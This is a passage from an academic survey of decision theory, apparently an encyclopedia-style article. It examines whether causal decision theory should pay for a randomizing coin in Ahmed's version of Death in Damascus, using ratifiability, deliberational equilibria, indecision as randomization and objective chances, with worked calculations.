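A ratifiable option has a shortfall of zero. With a fee of 1, perfect prediction and q at one half, each city has a shortfall of 10 and the coin has a shortfall of 1, so none of the three is ratifiable. If you choose the option with the smallest shortfall, you buy the coin. You will still wish you had gone straight to a city, but only to save the fee. If you choose a city, you will wish you had gone to the other one, where you would have lived.

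The rule also keeps the causalist's answer to Newcomb's problem, since taking both boxes has no shortfall and taking one box falls short by $1,000. In a comment on Schwarz's post, Dmitri defends a similar standard, that you should choose the option that gives you the best news about how much your choice improves things. On this view, bad news about the rest of the world does not count against an option.

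*Tournament Decision Theory* discusses a family of such rules, which compare each option with a benchmark calculated by supposing that you choose that option. If the benchmark is the highest value, the result is the smallest-shortfall rule. Ralph Wedgwood has defended a version that uses the average value instead. The average is 14/3 in every row of the first table. This version also favours buying, because each city falls short by about 4.67 and the coin by only about 0.67.

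The smallest-shortfall rule also doesn't require Death to be perfectly reliable, or buyers to think he is equally likely to be in either city. For any r above one half, each city has a shortfall of 20r − 10. The coin's shortfall is Δ + |10q − 5|. Even if Death waits in Damascus for every buyer, the coin's shortfall is only 6 at a fee of 1, compared with 10 for each city when he predicts perfectly.

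*Tournament Decision Theory* objects that rules of this kind can require you to choose a dominated option, one that is never better than some alternative and is sometimes worse. Its example adds a third city, Babylon, to a version of the story. Going to Babylon is worth −1 whatever Death has predicted. Going to either of the other cities is worth −1 if he has predicted Babylon, and 0 or more if he has predicted anything else. If you go to Babylon, you could not have done better elsewhere, so it has no shortfall and the rule selects it.

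A higher price can lead to the same kind of mistake. Suppose Death predicts perfectly, q is one half, and the merchant's fee is 8, payable whether you live or die. The coin is now worth 5 − 8 = −3 wherever Death is waiting. Going to a city is worth 0 if Death is there and 10 if he is not, so both cities are better than the coin wherever he is. But the coin has a shortfall of 8 and each city has a shortfall of 10, so the rule still requires you to buy the coin, even though causalists and evidentialists would both refuse it at that price.

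## Following the deliberation to its resting point

Once the merchant charges a fee, all three options fail the ratifiability test, so a causalist needs another way to reach a decision. Brian Skyrms offered one, a model of deliberation that Armendt traces to a 1982 paper and to Skyrms's book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). In this model, you start unsure what you will do. Each calculation shifts your expectations a little, and you continue until another calculation would give you no reason to shift them.

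### The steps of the model

You begin with a credence in each of your options. Let d be your credence that you will stay in Damascus, a your credence that you will go to Aleppo, and c your credence that you will buy the coin. The three add up to 1. You then repeat four steps:

1. Work out p, your credence that Death is in Damascus. If he predicts perfectly and q is one half, then p = d + c/2.
2. Use p to calculate the causal expected utility of each option.
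3. Average these values, weighting each by your credence that you will choose that option. The result, E, is your present expectation of how things will turn out.
4. Raise your credence in options that are worth more than E, at the expense of the others.

Skyrms says that a rule for the last step "seeks the good" if it meets two conditions. It raises your credence only in options that are better than your present expectation, and it raises your total credence in those options. Many rules do this. Harper gives one of Skyrms's own in a note:

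new credence in A = (k × old credence in A + G(A)) / (k + sum of all the Gs)

G(A) is the amount by which U(A) exceeds E, or zero if it does not. The number k is an index of caution, and the higher it is, the more slowly you move towards an option that currently looks attractive.

Some philosophers object to the model's starting point. Isaac Levi argues that you cannot coherently assign probabilities to options while you are still choosing between them. Lu finds Alan Hájek's defence of such probabilities more convincing, and adds that a causalist can show without them that both cities are unstable choices, by supposing that the choice has been made. But you need credences about what you will do to find out where deliberation ends.

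### Two rounds with a fee of 1

Suppose that d is 0.6, a is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and that your caution index is 10. Then p is 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65, which makes Damascus worth 3.5, Aleppo worth 6.5 and the coin worth 4. Your present expectation is

E = 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.3 × 6.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.45

Only Aleppo is worth more than this, by 2.05. Harper's formula therefore gives

d = (10 × 0.6) / 12.05 = 0.498

a = (10 × 0.3 + 2.05) / 12.05 = 0.419

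c = (10 × 0.1) / 12.05 = 0.083

You now think you are less likely to stay, so you also think Death is less likely to be in Damascus, and p falls to 0.539. Aleppo is still the best option, but by a smaller margin. A second round moves your credences in the same direction.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence that you will stay (d) | 0.6 | 0.498 | 0.474 |
| Credence that you will go to Aleppo (a) | 0.3 | 0.419 | 0.447 |
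| Credence that you will buy the coin (c) | 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.079 |
| Credence that Death is in Damascus (p) | 0.65 | 0.539 | 0.513 |
| U(Damascus) | 3.5 | 4.61 | 4.87 |
| U(Aleppo) | 6.5 | 5.39 | 5.13 |
| U(coin) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Present expectation (E) | 4.45 | 4.89 | 4.92 |

At the start, the coin is worth more than staying in Damascus, but the probability that you will choose it still falls. An option's probability rises only if the option is worth more than E, and the chance that you will go to Aleppo already puts E above 4.

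After two more rounds, you are almost evenly divided between the cities, and the coin's share is 0.076. Both cities are now worth about 5, slightly more than E, because E still includes some chance that you will pay the fee. The cities' shares therefore rise and the coin's falls, but very slowly. When each city is worth exactly 5, 1/c grows by 2Δ/k each round. With a fee of 1 and a caution index of 10, that is 0.2 per round, and c takes more than 400 further rounds to fall to 0.01. With a fee of 0.01, the same fall would take about a hundred times as long. Your credence that you will buy the coin approaches zero but never reaches it in a finite number of rounds.

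### When the coin gains ground

The coin does better if you begin nearly certain of one city. Suppose d is 0.98 and a and c are each 0.01. Death is then almost certainly in Damascus, so staying is worth 0.15, Aleppo is worth 9.85 and the coin is worth 4. Since you expect to stay, E is 0.29. Aleppo and the coin are both worth more than that, and after one round your credences are 0.421 for Damascus, 0.415 for Aleppo and 0.164 for the coin.

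The coin's share rose because the coin is much better than what you were expecting to do, although Aleppo is better still. But the cities are now worth 4.97 and 5.03 and E has risen to 4.84, so the coin's share falls to 0.159 in the next round and keeps falling after that.

With a perfect predictor and q at one half, the coin is worth more than E exactly when

(d − a)² > Δ(1 − c)/5

The coin's share can rise only if this condition holds. Even then, it may fall if your credence in the coin is already high and one of the cities is worth much more. If c is close to zero and the fee is 1, the condition requires you to be more than about 72 per cent sure of one of the cities. With a smaller fee, the coin's share can rise when you are less sure.

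An incautious deliberator can keep returning to this lopsided state. If you start from the original credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 but lower the caution index from 10 to 1, your credence that you will go to Aleppo jumps from 0.3 to 0.77 after one round. Damascus then looks far better, and after the next round your credence that you will stay is 0.76. Your credences never settle, and end up swinging between the two cities, with about 0.72 on one, 0.10 on the other and 0.18 on the coin. Even then you never have a reason to buy the coin, because the better city is always worth about 8.1.

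Armendt notes that rules that work in separate steps can oscillate like this, and that making your adjustments progressively smaller guarantees that you will settle. If you adjust continuously instead, you reach equilibrium in the original Death in Damascus without oscillating.

### Why there is only one resting point

At a resting point, no option is worth more than E. E is an average of the options' values, weighted by your credences that you will choose them. An average equals the highest value only if every option with a positive weight has that value. So at a resting point, every option you think you might choose must be tied for best.

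Ahmed proved that at least one city is always worth more than the coin, so the coin can't be tied for best and c is 0. You also can't be certain of going to one city, because Death would then be there and the other city would be worth 10. So you must have some credence in going to each city, and the two must be equally good, which happens only when p is one half. With c at 0 and a perfect predictor, p equals d, so d and a are both one half.

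This state is a resting point. Each city is worth 5, the coin is worth 5 − Δ and E is 5, so no option is worth more than E. The argument works for every rule that seeks the good, since the choice of rule affects only how you reach this state. It also works for any reliability above one half and any value of q, because q no longer matters once you are certain you will not buy the coin. Lu sketches a similar proof and adds an explanation from game theory. An even mixture of the two cities is worth more than the coin wherever Death is, so adding the coin to the original story leaves its equilibrium unchanged.

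Making the cities unequal moves the resting point but does not make the coin worth paying for. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, describes a game show host who puts $100 in whichever of two boxes he predicts you will leave closed. You get an extra $10 for opening box A, and deliberation ends with a credence of 0.55 that you will open A. Similarly, if being in Damascus is worth an extra 1, you end with a credence of 0.55 that you will stay there and 0.45 that you will go to Aleppo. At those credences, the coin is still worth less than either city by the amount of the fee.

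If the coin is free, there are many resting points. The coin is worth 5 whatever you believe, so it ties with the cities whenever p is one half. If q is also one half, that happens whenever d equals a. You could then rest, for example, evenly divided between the cities, evenly divided between all three options, or certain that you will take the coin. Where you end up depends on where you begin. If you start from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with a caution index of 10, you settle at about 0.44 for each city and 0.11 for the coin. You can rest at certainty about the coin only if q is one half. If q is 0.7, your credence in taking the coin can be at most 5/7 at a resting point, because above that Death would probably be in Damascus and Aleppo would look better.

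Even a tiny fee removes all of these resting points except the one at which you are certain not to buy. If the fee is small, your probability of buying may take a very long time to fall to zero.

### What you may do when deliberation ends

At the resting point, you are evenly divided and neither city looks better, but you still have to go to one of them before Death comes tomorrow. Theorists who accept the model disagree about what a rational person may do next, and about whether you needed to reach the resting point at all.

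In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2008) starts from the principle that rational people should not be able to foresee regretting their decisions. Becoming certain that you will choose a particular city violates this principle, but if you are evenly divided between the two, calculating again gives you no reason to change your mind. He therefore holds that a rational person ends deliberation in equilibrium, and calls the theory "deliberational decision theory".

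His theory applies to your credences about what you will do, not to the act itself. It requires you to give equal credence to going to Damascus and going to Aleppo, but if you then go to Aleppo, it doesn't classify the journey as rational or irrational. He admits that this is "odd, to say the least", but he adopts it because he thinks the usual alternative, treating a mixed decision as handing the choice over to a chance device, is worse. He says that people seldom have such a device, and that anyone who had one would face a different problem, with a separate option for each of the device's settings.

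Arntzenius also argues that equilibrium credences exist whenever there are finitely many options and states and the updating rule is continuous, meaning that small changes in your credences never produce sudden jumps. He relies on Brouwer's fixed point theorem. In the merchant's case, each way of dividing your credence between three options corresponds to a point in a triangle. An updating rule sends each point to some point in the triangle, and by the theorem, a continuous rule must leave at least one point where it is.

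He doesn't think a real person has to work through the rounds. An ideally rational person would never have the wrong credences, so he treats the rounds as a way of seeing that an equilibrium exists. He adds that if there are several equilibria, you should be in one with the highest expected utility. With a free coin, this rule excludes none of them, since E is 5 at every equilibrium. With a paid coin, the only equilibrium is one in which you are certain that you will not pay.

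Plommer objects that E is the wrong measure of what your indecision is worth if Death can foresee which city you will finally go to. He still thinks Arntzenius may be right about the credences you should end with, but prefers the reason James Joyce gave in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012).

Joyce's reason, as Armendt explains it, is that you should not act until you have taken account of all the relevant information that is freely available to you. Each round of deliberation gives you such information, because learning which way you are leaning gives you evidence about where Death is. If you set off for Aleppo after the first round, you would be ignoring evidence you already had. Deliberation stops providing new evidence only at equilibrium, so on Joyce's view, CDT recommends throughout your deliberation whatever it would recommend at equilibrium.

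Unlike Arntzenius, Joyce also says what you may do. According to Lu, he allows any option that has a positive probability at equilibrium, or any mixture of such options. You may go to either city, and you need no reason to choose one over the other. Buying the coin has a probability of zero at equilibrium and is worth less than going to either city, so Joyce does not allow it.

Armendt thinks both accounts add something CDT does not need. He thinks you should apply the ordinary theory to the beliefs you have when you act. If you stop after two rounds of the worked example, Aleppo is worth 5.13 and Damascus 4.87, so you should go to Aleppo. If you continue until the cities are tied, you may go to either. He points out that deliberation takes time and effort, and that finding the equilibrium can be hard when the options are less evenly matched. He suggests that once you see your reasoning is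 heading for a tie, you can "just pick". Like Joyce, he does not count foreseeable regret against the choice.

Armendt uses this view to defend CDT against Egan's case of the would-be killer who may have a brain lesion. If you start out thinking you probably don't have the lesion, CDT favours shooting. Egan finds that advice irrational, because if you decide to shoot, you should expect to miss. Armendt replies that the decision has changed your beliefs, and that CDT applied to your new beliefs favours not shooting. He thinks Egan treats CDT as still giving advice that was right only for your earlier beliefs.

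A causalist cannot give the same reply to Ahmed, because the paid coin is not the best option at any stage of deliberation, whereas each option in Egan's case is best at some stage. Critics therefore don't have to rely on outdated beliefs to show that CDT rejects the coin. Instead of buying it, Armendt's deliberator goes to whichever city looks better when time runs out, and Joyce's picks a city. Arntzenius's deliberator is certain not to pay.

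### Joyce on paying for the coin

Joyce discussed a version of Ahmed's case in a 2018 chapter, "Deliberation and Stability in Newcomb Problems and Pseudo-Newcomb Problems". *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Gallow's review of the book containing the chapter, illustrates the argument with two vials. One contains poison, the other water, and you must drink one. An evil genius has put the poison in the vial she predicted you would choose, and she is right 60 per cent of the time. You can pay a very small sum to choose by tossing a coin. She cannot predict how the coin lands, and if she predicted that you would use it, she tossed a coin of her own to decide where to put the poison.

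Paying would raise your chance of survival from 40 to 50 per cent. On Joyce's account, you should nevertheless deliberate until you are equally likely to choose either vial and certain not to pay. Then you should pick one. By "picking" he means settling on one of several equally good options by a process that does not respond to differences in their value. He calls picking "inherently arational", or neither rational nor irrational. Your reasoning is over by then, so noticing that you are leaning towards the left vial does not restart it.

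Joyce thinks that CDT would advise you to pay if the choice came in two stages, where you first decide whether to use the coin and, if you decline, choose a vial yourself later. Your later choice is then a consequence of your present decision, and you expect it to go wrong 60 per cent of the time. Joyce suggests that people who feel they should pay in the original case are confusing it with this one.

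The same change would make the merchant's coin a good purchase. Suppose he offers you the coin tonight and, if you refuse, you choose a city tomorrow. With Death 99 per cent reliable, you expect a 1 per cent chance of surviving if you refuse, so refusing is worth 0.1. Buying the coin for a fee of Δ is worth 5 − Δ. A causalist should now pay any fee below 4.9, the same limit as for an evidentialist in Ahmed's version. The two theories agree because, as Gallow explains, CDT takes account of the correlation between your choice and the prediction when the choice lies in the future.

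Gallow finds Joyce's defence compelling in other respects but does not see why the two cases should differ. When your reasoning ends in a tie between the vials, you still have to pick one, just as in the two-stage case, and picking is just as likely to lead you to the poison. Joyce can answer that your options are the left vial and the right vial, not "picking between them", and that each vial taken separately looks better than the coin. Gallow replies that it is then hard to make sense of the advice that you may pick a vial but, if asked beforehand whether to let yourself pick, should pay to prevent it.

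## Asking whether indecision is already a free coin

On the deliberational versions of CDT, you finish your calculations evenly divided between the two cities, and something other than calculation then sends you to one of them. If it works like a fair coin, you already have what the merchant is selling. A causalist can say that CDT is right to recommend refusing his offer, because accepting would waste money.

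### The undecided traveller as a coin

Harper explains how indecision could replace a coin. At the resting point, you are equally likely to go to either city, and your reasoning corrects any lean towards one of them. Harper says that someone whose reasoning controls his intentions this well "will have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". If he then had to choose at once, or chose on a whim, the objective chance that he would stay would be one half.

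Harper assumes here, as he does for a coin, that Death can foresee the odds but not the result. Your indecision is then worth 5, more than the merchant's coin by the amount of the fee. If you leaned toward one city, Death could wait there, as with a biased coin.

Lu applies this to Ahmed's case and asks why anyone would pay to randomize when they can do it for free. Even someone who can't randomize in their head could toss their penny instead of giving it to the merchant.

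This is why Ahmed has to assume that Death can foresee the tie-break. If your indecision will send you to Aleppo, Death is already there. Death must also be able to foresee how a penny of your own would land.

### Four versions of Death's foresight

In the blog post *Dicing with death*, Schwarz compares how well followers of CDT and EDT would do on average under each of the four combinations of what Death can and cannot foresee. The table gives his results for a fee of 1 and a Death who never mispredicts people who decide on a city.

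| What Death can foresee | Causalist's average | Evidentialist's average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the toss | 5, from indecision | 4, from buying the coin |
| The toss but not the tie-break | 5, from indecision | 0, from deciding on a city |
| The tie-break but not the toss | 0, from indecision | 4, from buying the coin |
| Both the tie-break and the toss | 0, from indecision | 0, from deciding on a city |

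These averages are what people would actually get, which can differ from the causal expected utilities they calculate beforehand.

Schwarz concludes that the story is a counterexample to EDT in both cases where Death can't foresee the tie-break, which seems too strong. If Death can foresee neither process, an evidentialist who could leave the choice to her own indecision would value that at 5 and prefer it to the coin. She pays the merchant only if she has no such option. If Death can foresee the toss but not the tie-break, the coin is worth −1 to her and each city is worth 0. She may decide on Aleppo and die, as Schwarz says, but EDT doesn't require that decision, because she is indifferent between the cities. If she lets an unforeseeable tie-break choose for her, she too survives half the time.

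When Death can foresee both processes, nobody escapes him. Schwarz says EDT then allows any choice, although an evidentialist would still avoid the coin because of the fee.

CDT has a problem only when Death can foresee the tie-break but not the toss, which is the case Ahmed describes. Causalists who refuse the coin and remain undecided always die, while half of those who pay for it survive.

This problem can arise even if Death predicts tie-breaks imperfectly. Let t be the probability that he is right about where an undecided person will go. Indecision then yields an average of 10(1 − t), so buyers do better whenever the fee Δ is less than 10t − 5. This requires t to be above 0.6 if the fee is 1, but only slightly above 0.5 if the fee is tiny.

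### Certain to die, with each city worth 5

At the resting point in Ahmed's case, CDT values each city at 5, as if you had an even chance of surviving. But you know that Death has foreseen the tie-break, so you are certain to die. You can hold both views without contradiction, because your credences look like this:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| You will stay in Damascus | 0.5 | 0 |
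| You will go to Aleppo | 0 | 0.5 |

You survive only in the two possibilities that have a credence of 0. However, CDT calculates the value of going to Aleppo by multiplying your total credence that Death is in Damascus, which is 0.5, by 10. All of that credence belongs to the possibility in which you stay in Damascus. In that possibility, you would live if you went to Aleppo, but you don't go.

Plommer illustrates the same gap with a bet about pets. An animal shelter is sending you two brothers, Tom and Tim, and has tossed a coin to decide whether to send cats or dogs. A friend offers you a $100 bet about Tim's species. If Tom is a cat, you must bet that Tim is a dog, and if Tom is a dog, that Tim is a cat. You are sure to lose, because the brothers' species determines both which bet you make and which bet loses. Your friend is therefore wrong to argue that the combination is fair because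 either bet would be fair by itself. If Death can foresee the tie-break, your indecision is a bet of this kind, because each city offers an even chance of survival but you always go to the one where Death is.

Plommer thinks that Death in the original story must be able to foresee where you will actually go. If he could foresee only the probabilities, anyone could randomize and have an even chance of escaping him, which would defeat the point of the tale. Harper, one of the two philosophers who had turned the tale into a decision problem, assumed the opposite in 1986.

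The survival ticket from *death in damascus* shows the difference between indecision and a coin toss in dollars. The ticket costs $1 and pays $11 if you live. You decide whether to buy it at the same time as you choose a city. If you are evenly divided about where Death is, adding a ticket to either city seems to give you an even chance of gaining $10 or losing $1, for an average gain of $4.50. Your deliberation therefore ends with you evenly divided between Damascus and Aleppo, with a ticket in either case. The article credits this objection to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. If Death has foreseen the tie-break, the ticket never pays and you have lost $1. If you were tossing the merchant's coin, the same ticket would pay half the time.

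Under CDT, however, you should refuse the ticket if someone offers it separately while you are still undecided about the city. Buying it has no effect on whether you survive, so you can treat "I will survive" and "I will die" as the states. Your credence that you will survive is 0, so the ticket is worth −$1. With the same beliefs, then, you should buy the ticket as part of a package with a city but refuse it by itself. The seller of the package isn't exploiting any private information, since you also know that the ticket will not pay.

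### Why the undecided state is then unstable

Skyrms takes E, your present expectation, as the value of being undecided. Schwarz argues in *Dicing with death* that this is sometimes the wrong measure. For example, if being undecided caused you severe pain, it would be worse than the average of the options you were considering.

Death's ability to foresee the tie-break has a similar effect. At the supposed resting point E is 5, but staying undecided means certain death, so the state is really worth 0. Going to either city is worth 5 and the coin is worth 5 − Δ, so all three options are better than staying undecided. So on Schwarz's view, even indecision is not an equilibrium, and CDT does not recommend it.

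Nor does any other state pass the test. Let c be your credence that you will buy the coin. If Death can foresee where you will go without it, you have a chance of surviving only if you buy, so

value of your state = c × (5 − Δ)

This is never more than 5 − Δ, while the better of the two cities is always worth at least 5. So whatever state you are in, going to one of the cities looks better. This holds even if you are certain that you will buy the coin, because you could then save the fee by going straight to a city. In the worked example from the last section, with credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a fee of 1, Schwarz's correction lowers the value of your state from 4.45, which was Skyrms's average, to 0.4.

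Plommer adds that even a slight change in the odds would be an improvement. Suppose that you have a chance x of staying, that Death has foreseen the result, and that raising this chance would never make you leave if you were otherwise going to stay. Switching to a chance y would then be worth 10 × |y − x|, because the switch would have a probability of |y − x| of changing your destination and proving Death wrong. If you start with even odds, switching to a 60 per cent chance of staying is worth 1, and deciding firmly on either city is worth 5.

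By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous updating rule must still leave some set of credences unchanged, but you now have reason to change those credences. If you use Skyrms's updating formula with Schwarz's measure and a fee of 1, your credences stop moving when you give about 0.27 to the coin and divide the rest evenly between the cities. Your state is then worth about 1.1, while the coin is worth 4 and each city is worth 5. You therefore have reason to raise all three credences, but they can't all rise because they must add up to 1.

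Schwarz admits that it is "a little awkward" for CDT to permit no choice and no state of indecision. The formula above could serve as a backup rule for ranking the unstable states. Its value is highest when c is 1, so the best of them is being certain that you will buy. A causalist who adopts this ranking can agree with Ahmed about the coin, but only by adding to the ordinary test of causal expected utility.

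In his later post on problems without equilibria, Schwarz makes the instability more vivid with a Death who always foresees how indecision will end but is right only 60 per cent of the time about people who decide firmly. Deciding on a city gives you a 40 per cent chance of surviving, and staying undecided gives you none. But whichever city you chose, you would think that the other gave you a 60 per cent chance, which is a problem for the tempting answer that you should just decide on either one. Schwarz is not sure what to say about this. If the merchant turned up, his coin would raise your chance to 50 per cent.

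### Whether indecision is something you can choose

In a comment on that post, Dmitri objects that Schwarz's approach makes the theory contradict itself. Suppose that indecision is an extra option, worth 0 wherever Death is. Skyrms's method gives this option a probability of zero and again leaves you evenly divided between the cities. Since being evenly divided is indecision, the theory would both require you to be undecided and forbid it. Dmitri concludes that indecision should not count as an option. Schwarz agrees, but says that deliberation can still end in indecision. Any theory that allows this has to take account of what you lose by it.

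Arntzenius's theory seems to avoid the problem, because it concerns only your credences and doesn't treat indecision as a state that causes you to act. Schwarz is dissatisfied with this for two reasons. First, he wants a decision theory to connect beliefs and desires with behaviour, so that one could use it as instructions for building an ideal agent. Second, he imagines a case in which Death's sister will strike you down if you end up unsure what you will do. You would then have a reason to avoid uncertainty even if there were no mechanism for resolving it.

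Once you are evenly divided, Joyce lets you pick either city or randomize between them. Plommer agrees that you may pick, but not that you may randomize in your head when the predictor can foresee the result, since doing so is then worth less than going to either city. It is hard to see how you could pick a city without randomizing. If the cities look equally good, you have no reason to pick Damascus over Aleppo, so something else has to settle it, and Death has foreseen what that will be.

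### Lu's two accounts of how Death predicts

A causalist can avoid all of this if Ahmed's Death is impossible. Lu doubts that anyone could coherently believe in a Death who can foresee the tie-break. You can't know where you will go while you are undecided, because knowing would upset the equilibrium. Lu therefore asks how Death could know, and considers two explanations.

The Regression Hypothesis is that Death fits many statistical models to your past behaviour and uses the best one to predict your next move. Lu objects that such models fail when circumstances change, just as financial models fail when the structure of a market shifts. You may have visited Aleppo every Monday of your life, but meeting Death on a Sunday changes what you are likely to do the next day. Death also could not have learned from earlier meetings with you. If you had met him before, you would probably be dead, and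 if you had survived many meetings, you would have no reason to think he was good at predicting you.

This objection overlooks what Death could learn from other people. He may have met thousands of travellers and recorded where the undecided ones went, and Lu's hypothesis allows him to use general knowledge about human behaviour. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that ordinary statistical patterns could make a real predictor accurate enough for CDT and EDT to disagree about Newcomb's problem, though not nearly perfect. Ahmed needs Death to be only modestly accurate if the merchant's fee is small.

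Death can rely only on patterns that you don't know about or can't apply to yourself. If you knew that most undecided people end up staying where they are, you would expect to stay, you would think that Death was probably in Damascus, and you would no longer be undecided. That restriction is demanding, but it isn't incoherent.

Lu's other explanation, the Simulation Hypothesis, is that Death has unlimited computing power and access to your beliefs and desires. He runs a copy of your reasoning with the same information and decision procedure, and sees what it chooses. Lu accepts that this could explain the predictor's success in Newcomb's problem, where your reasoning leads to a definite choice. But in Damascus, the copy would stop at the same even division as you. Since your final move seems random from your own point of view, Lu concludes that even a perfect simulation of your deliberation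 could not predict it.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a process can seem random to you without being random. Perhaps you go to whichever city you thought of last, or perhaps some fact about your nerves settles it. If the process is deterministic, a copy of you that includes it will end up in the same city as you. Lu's version of the hypothesis copies only your reasoning, but a Death with unlimited computing power could copy the rest of your brain too.

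Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, define the two kinds of prediction at issue here. In their model, Bob sends a robot to play a game for him, and Alice can pay to simulate the robot first. She learns the probability of each action from a mixed-strategy simulation, and the action the robot will actually choose from a pure-strategy simulation. Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors and the robot uses an internal random number generator to choose each move a third of the time. Mixed-strategy simulation is useless to Alice, but with pure-strategy simulation she wins every time. Lu's Death is capable only of mixed-strategy simulation, whereas Ahmed's Death can use pure-strategy simulation on your mind but not on the merchant's coin.

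It also matters when the random choice happens. If Bob randomly picks one of three robots, each of which can make only one move, Alice will learn the move from either kind of simulation. Likewise, if you already had the habits that break your ties when Death wrote his entry, he could have foreseen their effect, even if chance played a part in giving you those habits.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives an example of what happens when a simulation copies the tie-break too. A predictor simulates an agent who may take one of two boxes or neither, and puts $3 in whichever box the simulated agent does not take. If the simulated agent takes neither, the predictor chooses a box for the money at random. If the simulated and real agents can randomize independently, the best policy to adopt in advance is to choose a box at random, and the version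 of CDT that the paper examines recommends this too. If their random choices always match, a real agent who takes a box always finds it empty, so the best policy is to take neither. CDT does not select that policy, because taking the box that the simulated agent was less likely to take always looks better. Harper's free coin therefore works against a simulator only if the real and simulated agents toss it independently.

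Lu still has a point about the information Death would need. Death made his entry weeks ago, and something that happens tonight, such as a noise in the street, may finally tip you towards one city. Even in a deterministic world, a copy of your brain would not be enough to predict your choice if it lacked that input. Ahmed can stipulate that Death also knows about the noise, but he then has to say that the merchant's coin is different because it is indeterministic, as Lu's own retelling describes it.

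Neal thinks that predicting a person's choice almost perfectly would require simulating their thoughts. If functioning in the right way is enough to have a mind, the simulation would be conscious, and you couldn't tell whether you were the simulation or the original. Neal argues that CDT would then recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because your choice might cause the predictor to put the million in that box.

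This reasoning does not lead a causalist to buy the merchant's coin. Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the traveller or Death's simulation of him, you want the traveller to live either way, and you are evenly divided about which city your counterpart will choose. If you are the traveller, either city gives you an even chance of avoiding the one the simulation chose. If you are the simulation, your choice sends Death to a city, and the traveller has an even chance of going to the other one. Each city is therefore still worth 5. Choosing the coin is worth 5 − Δ if you are the traveller and 5 if you are the simulation, because the traveller is equally likely to be in either city and your choice as the simulation doesn't make him pay. On average the coin is worth 5 − Δ/2, so the possibility that you are a simulation only halves the causalist's reason for refusing it.

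## Putting objective chances into the calculation

Several founders of CDT stated the theory in terms of *objective chances*, which are probabilities in the world rather than in anyone's beliefs, such as a fair coin's 50% chance of landing heads. As Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Lewis treated each state as a hypothesis about what the chances would be if you chose each of your options. Skyrms used the factors outside your influence that, together with your choice, fix the chances. If the chance of Death being in a city depended on whether you went there, a theory of this kind might recommend the merchant's coin.

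Harper writes the formula as a double sum. In the notation used here, it is

U(A) = Σ P(C) Σ C(K | A) u(A, K)

C is a hypothesis about chances, and P(C) is your credence in it. C(K | A) is the chance, according to C, that Death is in location K given that you choose A. The inner sum gives the average payoff of A if C is true, and the outer sum averages these payoffs over all the hypotheses. Whether tossing the coin can be the best option in this calculation depends on whether C(K | A) changes with your choice.

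### Chances that do not depend on your choice

Death made his entry weeks ago, so where he will be is already settled. If the chance of something already settled is 0 or 1, there are only two hypotheses to consider. Either Death is certain to be in Damascus whatever you do, or he is certain to be in Aleppo whatever you do. Averaging over these hypotheses gives the cities and the coin the same values as in Ahmed's proof, so a causalist still refuses the coin.

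Bradley, in *Chance as a Guide to Life*, defends the principle that if two acts have the same good outcome and the same bad one, you should choose the act that gives the good outcome a higher chance. This principle applies only when you know the chances. You know that the coin gives you an even chance of survival, but you don't know the chance that either city offers, because that depends on which city Death's book names. If the book says Damascus, your chance of surviving is 1 if you go to Aleppo and 0 if you go to Damascus. Death's record of 99 correct predictions in 100 doesn't tell you these chances, so you can't use the principle to argue for the coin by comparing its even chance with a 1 in 100 chance in either city.

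Bradley makes the same point about a man who may have inherited a fatal disease that is more common among people who choose academic careers. Whether he has the disease is already settled, so becoming an athlete does not raise his chance of a long life. Bradley also argues that once you know the relevant chances, an act's causal and evidential values are the same. A traveller who had read the entry would go to the other city under either causal or evidential decision theory.

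Death's location might still be a matter of chance. Suppose that he will spin a wheel tonight to pick a city. Weeks ago, he marked the wheel to give Damascus a chance of 0.9 if he predicted that you would stay, and 0.1 if he predicted that you would leave. If you are 75 per cent confident that he marked it for Damascus, your credence that he will be there is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

Aleppo is then worth 7, Damascus 3 and the coin 5 − Δ, the same values as if he had already picked a city and you were 70 per cent confident that it was Damascus. Harper shows that the values always match in this way when the chances are independent of your choice, as game theory assumes when two players choose separately. C(K | A) is then the same for every A, and the average of these chances, weighted by your credence in each hypothesis, is your credence in K.

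Your choice can still be excellent evidence about how he marked the wheel. Harper illustrates the difference with a game in which you and an opponent each choose option 1 or option 2. You get 3 if you both choose 1, 2 if you both choose 2, 10 if you choose 2 and your opponent chooses 1, and nothing if you choose 1 and your opponent chooses 2. You are certain that your opponent will match you. An evidentialist therefore chooses 1, expecting 3 rather than 2. A causalist chooses 2, which pays more whatever the opponent does. A causalist could rule out the mismatched outcomes only if the *chance* of a match were 1 whichever option you chose, which is impossible because the two choices are independent.

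### Chances that vary with your choice

Now suppose the chance of Death being in Damascus is 0.99 if you stay, 0.01 if you leave and 0.5 if you buy the coin. Choosing either city yourself gives you a 0.01 chance of survival, so each is worth 0.1. The coin gives you a 0.5 chance, so it is worth 4 after a fee of 1, and a causalist should buy it.

If we treat Newcomb's problem the same way, the chance of finding the million is 0.99 if you take one box and 0.01 if you take both. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so the causalist takes one. The table compares the three assumptions, using p = 0.7 where the chances don't depend on your choice.

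| Chance of Death being in Damascus | U(Damascus) | U(Aleppo) | U(coin) | Same assumption in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already 0 or 1 | 3 | 7 | 4 | Take both boxes |
| Still open, but independent of your choice | 3 | 7 | 4 | Take both boxes |
| Varies with your choice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 | Take one box |

Assuming a weaker dependence hardly helps someone who wants to buy the coin and take both boxes. Let c be the chance that the prediction matches your choice. Buying the coin is better than going to either city when c is above 0.5 + Δ/10, which is 0.6 for a fee of 1. Taking one box is better than taking both when c is above 0.5005. So if the fee is at least 0.005, any dependence strong enough to justify buying the coin also justifies taking one box.

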